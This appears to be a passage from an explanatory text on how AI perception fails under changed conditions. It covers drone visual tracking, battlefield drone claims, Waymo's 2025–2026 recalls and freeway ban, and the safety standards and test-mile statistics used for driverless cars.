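Scharre told Task & Purpose that the trial didn't represent what such systems could do by 2023. Current detectors were trained on far more varied images of people, and some would presumably recognise a somersaulting Marine. But his broader point still holds, because the other side in a war keeps inventing new behaviour and training data will always lack some of it.

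### How a camera follows one object

Early Maven models processed each video frame separately, so the boxes they drew around objects flickered and distracted the analysts, as Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. If a detector finds an object in 60% of frames, and detections are independent from frame to frame, each box lasts an average of 2.5 frames before disappearing, or less than a tenth of a second at 30 frames per second.

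Visual tracking avoids this by following one chosen object from frame to frame. A drone filming a cyclist is a typical civilian use. The cyclist's friend draws a box around her on the screen, and the tracker stores what is inside the box as a template. In the next frame, it compares the template with each position near her last known one and moves the box to the best match. It then blends the new image into the template, because she will soon look different:

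new template = (1 − α) × old template + α × current image

Here α is the update rate. With α = 0.1, each new frame makes up a tenth of the template. Many modern trackers compare lists of numbers from a neural network instead of raw pixels, and some store several past views instead of blending them. Their designers still have to choose how much weight to give the latest frame.

A tracker in effect learns what its target looks like from a single example, so distribution shift can begin within seconds, for instance when a cyclist it is following turns a corner or rides into the shade.

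### How a tracker loses the cyclist

Suppose the drone hovers 50 metres from the road with its camera held still. The image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, so one metre at that distance spans about 33 pixels. A bicycle 1.8 metres long takes up about 60 pixels. At 10 m/s, the cyclist moves 11 pixels per frame.

Suppose the woman being tracked passes behind a tree for half a second, or 15 frames. If the tracker keeps its box where she vanished and continues to update, retaining 90% of the template at each frame, the original template's share falls to 0.9¹⁵, about 21%, and the rest comes from the bark. When she reappears, the tree matches the template better than she does, so the tracker stays on the tree.

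The designer can have the tracker stop updating its template whenever the match becomes poor. This protects the template while she is hidden, but it also blocks the updates needed when she turns and the camera sees her from behind. Either way, she has moved 167 pixels by the time she comes out, so a tracker that searches only within 100 pixels of her last position won't find her. It could shift the search area forward by assuming that she kept her speed, but this fails if she stopped behind the tree. It could instead search a wider area, but that would include more objects that look like her.

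A tracker can switch to a look-alike, which is worse than losing the target because nothing seems to be wrong. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, the cyclist scores 0.9 in the sun but 0.6 when she rides into the shade. A second cyclist in a similar jacket, still in the sun, scores 0.7, so the tracker switches to him. After one more second of updates, he makes up 96% of the template and scores about 0.9, so the tracker reports a good match on the wrong person.

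Blur has a similar effect on the score. If the drone turns at 60 degrees per second and each exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second, everything in the image smears over 38 pixels, more than half the length of the bicycle. Cameras use longer exposures in poor light, so the blur gets worse at dusk.

Small errors can add up even when nothing hides the cyclist. Suppose each new box sits a tenth of a pixel too far back. The tracker copies the shifted image into its template, which makes the shifted position the best match in the next frame. At 30 frames per second, the error grows by 3 pixels per second, and after 20 seconds the box contains only road. The match stays good because each frame closely resembles the one before. A ship's navigation filter accepts a slowly drifting satellite position for the same reason.

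A tracker can detect this drift by keeping its first template unchanged and comparing the current image in the box with it from time to time. This works only as long as the cyclist still resembles the first frame. Running a detector on the box would also reveal if it contained a tree, but not if it contained the wrong cyclist, and the detector has its own weaknesses in snow and darkness.

### When the box has the wrong size

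An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a cyclist who is 60 pixels tall at 50 metres is 120 pixels tall at 25 metres. A tracking box that stays the same size then covers only a quarter of her image. Trackers therefore estimate size as well as position, and some drones use that size to hold their distance from the target.

As a result, an error in the box causes an error in flight. If a drone is meant to stay 10 metres from a person but its box around them is 25% too small, it overestimates the distance and moves closer until the box reaches the expected size, at a real distance of 7.5 metres.

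Security researchers at the University of California, Irvine, showed in their FlyTrap project that someone can deliberately cause tracking errors. In their tests, commercial drones made to follow a person, including models from DJI and HoverAir, flew much closer than intended, near enough to be caught by hand or to crash. The technique could help people who are being stalked by a drone, but it could also disrupt drones used by police or film crews. A tracking error can cause a collision even when the drone's motors, navigation and radio link are working properly.

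### Success rates from the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine want drones that can follow a target by themselves mainly because of jamming. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio, and the link often fails near the front. With visual tracking, a person still chooses the target, but the drone can keep following it after the link is lost.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The paper is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so these figures are claims by users and sellers, not results from a published trial. CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These numbers are consistent with the success rates, because a success rate of p requires 1/p attempts on average, or 5 to 10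 drones at the old rates and about 1.3 at the new ones. But both sets of numbers may well come from the same people's impressions.

Even if the claimed figures are accurate, they measure resistance to jamming at least as much as the quality of the tracking. If jamming stops three quarters of piloted drones and 60% of the others succeed, the overall success rate is 15%. A drone that needs no link and is only as good as the pilot would then reach 60%, most of the way to the claimed figure. The definition of success is also generous, since the paper describes the aim as landing within a "reasonable radius" and not at a specific point. Operators presumably also use the feature only on targets where they expect it to work.

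The same paper lists sensor faults in harsh weather and difficulty with fast-moving or camouflaged targets among the problems that limit autonomy. Elsewhere it presents AI software as a way to counter camouflage and decoys that deceive the human eye. The two claims could be true of different kinds of camouflage, but the paper gives no figures for either.

### Moving targets and the return to cables

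*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank, gives a much less favourable assessment. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and still called the technology "raw" in May 2025. The manufacturer said the drones had trouble homing on moving targets, and the cameras on small piloted drones couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away. CSIS, by contrast, gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat.

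Different cameras could explain much of this gap, since the manufacturer was talking about cheap tactical drones and rated the guidance on larger fixed-wing drones more highly. His criticism is somewhat more credible because it runs against his commercial interest, but it is still one person's view.

In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The tracker may have switched to a similar-looking object, or failed to keep up as the vehicle grew quickly in the image. A mechanical fault is also possible, and the footage can't show which of these happened. Armies choose what they publish, so their videos are poor evidence of how often drones hit or miss.

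The two armies' purchases are better evidence than the success rates. Ukraine began purchasing 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Both sides also turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. The Institute for the Study of War suggests that Russia did so to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. A cable defeats jamming and leaves target recognition to a person, so its popularity suggests that soldiers trusted the software less than the success rates imply, at least until mid-2025, although cost probably mattered too.

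The institute describes a newer Russian drone, then in field tests, that reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator's approval. If that is accurate, there is nobody to catch the drone's recognition errors.

### Spray on the lens

The United States has tried to put Maven's models on its own drones for a possible war with China. This meant moving software from satellite images to cameras on small boats, a larger change of viewpoint than in the Air Force experiment. Manson told Hendrix that spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a vessel, much as slush can obscure a driverless taxi's sensors.

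The developers gathered an enormous amount of new data, including images from port cameras, buoys and warships. When they tried to build a submarine detector, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. By summer 2025, the models could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Even so, Manson says in Bateman and Manson that automatic target recognition has not been successful on these drones. She attributes much of this to late deliveries, difficult integration and drone makers who preferred their own software, so distribution shift is only part of the explanation.

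Officials have suggested to her that the military could accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a miss at sea hits water rather than civilians. The software would only have to detect a ship in an area that commercial ships had had time to leave. This is a sensible way to make a weak detector's task easier, but someone has to know that the civilian ships have really gone. People usually check this using the positions the ships broadcast, which were often false in the Persian Gulf in 2026.

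## Waymo's recalls and service limits, December 2025 to November 2026

Restricting where software operates can make up for some of its weaknesses, and Waymo did this repeatedly in 2026. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed five recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They concerned school buses, floodwater, closed freeway lanes (twice) and police hand signals. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so each recall meant a software update or a new limit on where they could drive. In most of these cases, the cars detected what was unusual but responded incorrectly.

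### School buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm retracts. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December for 3,067 cars. The cars had detected the bus, since they slowed or stopped for it. But they also had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

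The feature had not caused this behaviour in earlier releases. The new release changed the predictions the feature received, which amounts to a distribution shift within the car's own software. Cruise's collision with a bus in 2023 also followed a software release rather than a change on the street.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November so that staying still for a school bus takes priority over getting out of its way. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions, but *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times reports that schools counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according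 to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued, and the NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a January case in which a car stopped behind a bus and then drove on because a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. Waymo's fix could not have prevented that because a person made the mistake.

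On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to review whether the fix was adequate. It had found that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents isn't public.

The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. The fault was active for about eight weeks, while the following year had roughly 36 school weeks. If the fix cut weekly incidents by three quarters, there would still be nine incidents after it for every eight before.

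Waymo said in a statement carried by The Straits Times that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but it suggests that incidents were more frequent in the months before March. If the incidents also stopped in March, they all fell within about 15 school weeks, and the weekly number dropped by less than half.

### The San Francisco power cut

One Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo's software had a rule to treat junctions with dark signals as all-way stops. Many cars instead stayed stopped and requested help from a remote worker, as Waymo had designed them to do when a situation is unclear.

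The support team couldn't keep up. Cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, and workers had to remove about 60 of them by hand. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf. Another car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The crew heading to the burning substation lost several minutes moving a stuck car. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. The company suspended service only after the mayor reached one of its chief executives and demanded that it do so.

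This was a common-cause failure. A remote worker is a good backup when one car can't handle a situation on its own, but the power cut left many cars needing help at once.

An invented fleet shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 remote workers, who each take one minute to answer a request. If every car asks for help once in two hours, about seven requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. Now suppose dark signals make each moving car ask every 20 minutes. The workers receive

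800/20 = 40

requests a minute but can answer only 20, so a queue of stationary cars builds up. It stops growing when so few cars are moving that they send only 20 requests a minute, which happens at 400 cars. By then half the fleet is standing in the street, and each car waits about 20 minutes. The request rate of a moving car rose sixfold, but the number of cars standing still rose from about 7 to 400.

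Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this problem, because a car that waits one minute for help at one dark junction would pass. The problem arises when hundreds of cars ask for help at once. Hiring more remote workers lets the company handle more requests, but a larger fleet uses up that added capacity.

San Francisco now uses geofences, virtual boundaries on a map, to keep robotaxis away from large events. Disruptions that affect many robotaxis at once are still a problem, though. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists traffic disruption around the city's Fourth of July fireworks among Waymo's later difficulties.

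### Floodwater in Texas and Georgia

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's recall filing for 3,791 cars, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. According to Traffic Technology Today, another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water on 4 April.

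Slowing down is a sensible response to most kinds of doubt, but a slow car can still lose grip or float in deep water. A car about 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide covers roughly 9 square metres, so every 10 centimetres of water above its underside lifts it with a force equal to the weight of about 900 kilograms. For a 2.2-tonne car, that removes around 40% of the load on its tyres, and their grip falls with it. The car begins to float when the water is about 25 centimetres above its underside, if little has leaked in.

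Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why the software continued. The limitation to faster roads suggests a possible reason, since stopping there risks a collision from behind. If so, the planner gave too little weight to a hazard it had rarely encountered, compared with the more familiar risk of a rear-end collision.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used maps and weather-related controls the same day to exclude some roads and weather conditions from the service while it worked on a final remedy. It did not change the driving software as part of the interim remedy. Within weeks, cars were entering flooded streets again. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May as a result.

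### Closed freeway lanes in the spring

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to give the cars better information about closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered a closed lane by driving between the cones that marked it. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead. Waymo suspended freeway driving on 19 May and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

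In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, Waymo gave two possible causes for the Bay Area entries. The software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, because a planner that compares the penalties for each option can make the same mistake in either case.

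Suppose a planner gives a cost of 10 to staying behind a hazard in its lane, and a cost of 15 to entering a closed lane. If it is certain that the next lane is closed, it stays where it is. But if the software gives the closure a probability of only 50%, the expected cost of moving over is

0.5 × 15 = 7.5

and the car drives between the cones. It would also do so at full certainty if an engineer had set the cost of a closed lane at 7.5.

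Raising the penalty for entering a closed lane to 40 fixes this example, since 0.5 × 40 = 20. The car now stays out of any lane with an estimated probability of closure above 25%. It still enters a closed lane if the layout is so unfamiliar that the software estimates the probability at 10%. The engineer could raise the penalty further, but a single stray cone might then keep the car out of an open lane and leave it waiting behind a broken-down truck.

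Waymo's update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles in those zones and allowed more remote help. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

### California's freeway ban

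Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Reports disagree on whether they entered together.

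In another incident, with no construction involved, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 and briefly used the shoulder. The patrol cars were holding back traffic to create a gap, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates the incident to 6 November. The car presumably detected slow vehicles ahead and free space beside them, and overtaking slow vehicles is normally allowed. The road surface and lane were unchanged, but the police had changed the rule for everyone behind them, so this looks like concept shift.

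The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November and announced this on the 17th, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, although it continued tests with a person behind the wheel.

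On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes. Rivers puts the number of cars at 4,488, apparently the entire driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events, but the fault in the other recall it filed on 19 November did lead to collisions or injuries.

### An officer hidden by traffic

The other recall stems from a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that an officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

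The car had recognised the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but it apparently stopped applying the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. The remedy is for the software to retain the instruction, but choosing how long to retain it is harder. An officer may walk away without waving the car on, and a car that keeps waiting blocks the junction. Cruise's car had the opposite fault when it kept relying on an old estimate of a bus's hidden front section.

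Waymo completed this update on 6 November, six months after the collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. No public evidence yet shows how well it works.

Waymo also kept limiting its service in bad weather. It paused service in San Francisco ahead of storms in late November and in Los Angeles on 1 December because of heavy rain. Pausing service across a whole city also stops trips on roads that would not flood, but it is probably more reliable than excluding selected roads, because it requires forecasting the storm, not the water level on each street.

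### Why the failures came back

Phil Koopman, an independent safety engineer, argued in June in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the problem lies in how the company makes repairs. He wrote that Waymo had kept operating after quick fixes for school buses, floods and construction zones, and that more incidents followed each time. He concluded that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice". The November incidents strengthen his criticism because they came after a full software remedy.

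Koopman is less convincing on the timing of the recalls. He notes that each one came only after prominent news stories, and concedes that this doesn't prove cause. Waymo responded quickly in the flood case, though its service restriction was the weak part of the response. It imposed the restriction on the day of the San Antonio incident and decided on the recall four days later, but the earlier case on 4 April should have been a warning.

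A restriction based on maps and forecasts works only for dangers listed in advance. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo improved its information about freeway closures, but in May its cars drove between cones into an adjacent closed lane. A road crew can move its cones overnight, and a flash flood can cover a street within minutes. A traffic break can't be on any map because it moves with the police cars. In such cases the car has to recognise the danger itself, and the restriction was introduced because cars had failed to do so.

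Software fixes are also limited because engineers develop them from known incidents. A fix can pass every test built from those incidents and still fail on a new layout. The school-bus fix changed the priority between two rules, but a car can pass a bus for other reasons, such as bad advice from a remote worker. Koopman asks whether a switch to end-to-end learning makes repairs harder. The question is reasonable because an engineer can't simply edit one rule in a large network, but Koopman offers no evidence that this was the cause.

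It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. The 13 entries Waymo listed in its June recall happened on only three days. Several cars with the same software met the same closures, so the entries are closer to three independent failures than to thirteen. The list has no entries between 19 April and 18 May, partly because of the restrictions, and then seven in one day. A month without entries after an update is therefore weak evidence that it fixed the problem.

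The cars also had more chances to fail as Waymo extended freeway service to Miami in May, to more of California in August and to Austin in September. The rate of entries per freeway mile may therefore have been lower in October and November than in spring. A regulator can't give that possibility much weight without the mileage, and each entry endangers road workers whatever the rate.

### What the crash rates measure

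In its defence, Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), a spokesperson claimed "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians", or about 92% fewer.

A comparison of this kind divides crashes by miles driven and compares the result with a human benchmark. City streets have more crashes per mile than freeways, so the human figures should come from similar roads in the same places. People also leave many small collisions unreported, so comparing all crashes is unfair to Waymo. Serious crashes are harder to hide, so comparing only those is more trustworthy, but they are so rare that measuring their rate reliably takes many more miles.

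As with snow, service pauses favour Waymo in the comparison with human drivers, because the human rate includes miles driven in storms, when Waymo's cars are parked. This probably explains only a small part of a 95% difference, since most crashes happen in ordinary weather.

Some independent evidence supports the general picture. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. But this compares Waymo with its own past, so it doesn't test the claim about human drivers. According to GSMinfo, San Francisco's city administration, which has little reason to praise the company after the power cut, considers the cars good in normal conditions and unreliable in unusual ones.

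These two judgments fit together arithmetically. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 0.01, or 95% fewer. Now suppose that one mile in a thousand takes the fleet through conditions it handles badly, where it has 2 serious crashes per million miles, ten times the human average. The overall rate becomes

0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 2 ≈ 0.012

which is still 94% below the human rate. A fleet can be much safer than people on average and much more dangerous than they are beside a road crew.

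Most of the failures in this record don't enter the crash rate, because nobody was hit. In November, Waymo reported more than half a million trips a week. At that volume, 13 entries into construction zones in a little over five weeks come to about one in 200,000 trips, and none of them counts as a crash. The crash rate also leaves out the ambulance that waited 40 minutes in San Francisco and any effect the delay had on the patient.

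In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. HeadTopics reports that the girl had climbed out of a stopped car in a line of traffic, that the Waymo car was going about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and that her injuries were minor. The investigators have to decide, among other things, whether a careful human driver would have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. They can't determine that from a crash rate averaged over all of Waymo's miles.

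## Showing reliability before release: operating limits, safety cases and test miles

Waymo learned of most of its 2026 faults after its cars had made mistakes on public roads. Before a release, a developer has less evidence. The developer states the conditions in which the car will drive, looks for what could go wrong in them, and runs tests to support a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Snow makes this harder because limits on snow are difficult to measure and few test miles include it.

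### Writing and measuring operating limits

Britain's standards body published an early template for operational design domains (ODDs), *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). It divides an ODD into scenery (such as road types, lane markings and surfaces), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. Developers can fill in a checklist or write sentences, but sentences are better for conditions that depend on each other, such as a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain.

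The template includes the operational design domain (ODD) of a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The ODD allowed light and moderate snowfall, rain up to 10 mm per hour and wind up to 15 m/s. It allowed snow on the ground in "small depths only" and excluded ice. Nobody can check "small depths" without a number, and excluding ice requires telling it from packed snow, which a gently driven car can't easily do.

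Falling snow is also hard to measure. Khastgir grades it by how far a person can see, which is more than 1 km in light snow, 500 metres to 1 km in moderate snow, and less than 500 metres in heavy snow. These grades correspond only loosely to what a lidar receives. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance V at which 5% of a light beam remains. If the air removes the same share of light in every metre, the fraction left after a distance x is

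e^(−3x/V)

where 3 is approximately ln 20. A pulse that travels to a car 100 metres away and back covers 200 metres. It keeps 55% of its strength at a visibility of 1 km and 30% at 500 metres, the two ends of the "moderate" grade. At 100 metres, which is simply "heavy", it keeps 0.2%. Khastgir also notes that the build-up of snow on surfaces may matter more than the snowfall rate, and visibility doesn't measure that at all.

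BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025) helps developers apply the international standard that grew out of this template. The standard has a clause on objective boundaries, but its final draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), does not cover test procedures or monitoring requirements for the conditions in an ODD. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest a safety margin around the expected conditions. They add that a system may struggle to detect the edge of its ODD and that validating an ODD is an open research question.

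One answer to this criticism is to write limits that the car can check continually, such as "the lidar still detects mapped buildings 100 metres away". This limit covers slush on the lidar's housing as well as falling snow. But operators can't tell from a weather forecast whether the car will meet it, so they still need a second, more cautious limit for planning the day's service.

In the European Union, the car has to enforce its own limits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires it to recognise conditions including snow, fog, light and lane markings, to anticipate leaving its ODD, and to stop safely when it reaches the boundary. The manufacturer still chooses the boundary. An operator can also enforce limits from outside the car, as Waymo does when it pauses service before a storm.

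### What the standards require

Carmakers use ISO 26262 to deal with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera. A working camera that films a snow-covered road has no fault, so this kind of hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, as well as foreseeable misuse. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such weaknesses, test the system in them, and change the design or the operational design domain (ODD) until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown hazards, which is the hardest part when conditions differ from the training data.

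UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main author was Koopman, the critic of Waymo's quick fixes. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, and it requires an independent assessment. Developers must also choose measurements that would show, after release, if the argument was wrong. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

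ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers use it alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which they derive safety requirements for each AI component, including the requirements for the vehicle, a definition of the possible inputs, and weaknesses discovered in operation. Much of the work concerns data, for example whether the training and test images cover the inputs the component will receive.

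*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for its AI components. The paper argues that the older standards don't make this conversion possible for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. The conversion is also difficult for driverless cars.

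### A snow-covered lane marking

Suppose a developer wants its operational design domain (ODD) to include two-way streets in light snow. Snow covers the centre line on one street. Although no component has broken, the lane detector mistakes the edge of a ploughed strip for the centre line and places the line a metre too far to the left, so the car moves into the oncoming lane.

A hazard analysis under ISO 21448 breaks a lane-detection failure in snow into a trigger (snow on the line), a weakness (the detector accepts other edges as lines), a dangerous action (crossing the centre of the road) and a possible harm (a head-on collision). The developer can't simply accept the risk, because the harm is severe, the trigger is common in winter and no driver is there to correct the steering.

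Excluding streets with snow-covered lane lines from the operational design domain (ODD) would remove the hazard, but it might close most of the service after every snowfall. The developer instead adds a check that compares the detected line with the lane's position on the stored map. If the two disagree, the car slows down and stops.

The developer then sets a target of at most one undetected lane error per million miles in snow. If the car meets two covered stretches per mile, the target allows one such error in 2 million stretches. The detector can then be wrong in one stretch in 2,000, provided that the map check misses only one in 1,000 of the detector's errors. The safety case could then make the following claims.

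| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Within its ODD, the car keeps to its lane when snow covers the centre line | The three claims below |
| The detector is wrong in at most 1 of 2,000 covered stretches | Tests on streets and in storms that supplied no training images |
| The map check misses at most 1 of 1,000 detector errors | Tests with known detector errors on surveyed roads |
| After an alarm, the car stops safely | Track tests on packed snow and ice |

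Hodge and colleagues recommend that people independent of the development team run such tests, using data that was unavailable during training. They also want developers to maintain the safety case for as long as the system operates, with a record of any violated requirements.

### What miles without a failure prove

Some of this evidence is a count of tests in which nothing went wrong. If a certain kind of crash happens independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

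e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in mixed weather without a particular kind of crash. The upper bound on the rate of such crashes is then 0.03 per million miles. If only 50,000 of those miles were in snow, the upper bound for snow is 60 per million miles, which is 2,000 times as high.

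The miles in sunshine can't improve the figure for snow. Snow accounts for 0.05% of the total, so if crashes happened only in snow, at 60 per million miles, the overall rate would be

0.0005 × 60 = 0.03 per million miles

That bound is for mixed weather, so a fleet with a good overall record can still have a high crash rate in snow. If the true rate in snow were 20 crashes per million miles, the fleet would still have a 37% chance of completing its 50,000 snow miles without a crash.

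The fleet would need to drive 15 million miles in snow without a serious crash to show that its rate there is below 0.2 per million miles, the invented human rate used earlier. People probably crash more often in snow, so a fair comparison might need fewer miles, but still far more than 50,000. A single serious crash in the fleet's 50,000 snow miles would raise the upper bound on its rate from 60 to about 95 per million miles.

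The formula also overstates how much test miles show, because it treats every mile as independent. Driving 50,000 miles in one storm reveals less than driving them over several winters. Strictly, each software release restarts the count. This matters in practice because new releases introduced the faults behind Cruise's bus collision and Waymo's school-bus violations. A developer can argue that old miles still count for parts of the software that didn't change, but that argument needs evidence too.

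In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many test miles it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

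Part of this argument is now dated, because Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles without a driver and 275 million no longer seems out of reach. The argument is still as strong as it was in 2016 for rare conditions. If one mile in 1,000 is in snow, a fleet has to drive 275 billion miles to collect 275 million in snow.

Dividing a claim into parts is meant to reduce the test miles required, but in the lane example it does so only if the developer creates detector errors artificially. Testing the overall target directly would take 3 million snow miles without an undetected error. Testing the detector alone takes only 6,000 covered stretches, or 3,000 snow miles. However, the map check has to catch 3,000 detector errors in a row, and at one error per 2,000 stretches, collecting them on the road would also take 3 million snow miles. Artificial errors may differ from those that real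 snow causes.

### When snow blinds two sensors

Multiplying the two error rates in the lane example assumes that the errors are independent. Developers make the same assumption when they rely on redundancy, meaning extra components that can take over if one fails. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model, developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s, to account for common-cause failures. If each of two sensors fails with probability q, and a fraction β of those failures affects both at once, the probability of losing both is approximately

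((1 − β)q)² + βq

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared ones.

Suppose that in snow, the front camera and front lidar are each blind in 2% of driving hours. If they fail independently, both are blind in 0.04% of hours, or one in 2,500. Now suppose that half of each sensor's blind hours are due to slush that covers both. With β = 0.5, the result is

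(0.5 × 0.02)² + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0101

The car therefore loses both sensors in about one hour in 99, which is 25 times as often as the independent estimate.

Adding a third sensor that the same slush also covers would only reduce the chance of all the sensors failing at once from 1.01% to 1.00%. A cleaning system that prevented nine tenths of the shared failures would reduce it to 0.11%, so heaters and wipers may improve safety in snow much more than another sensor would.

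The model's β is hard to estimate. Two different sensors rarely fail at the same time on dry roads, so an estimate from a year's records may be far too low for a winter storm. Different types of sensors can also share a software weakness, for example if engineers trained both detectors on data without snow.

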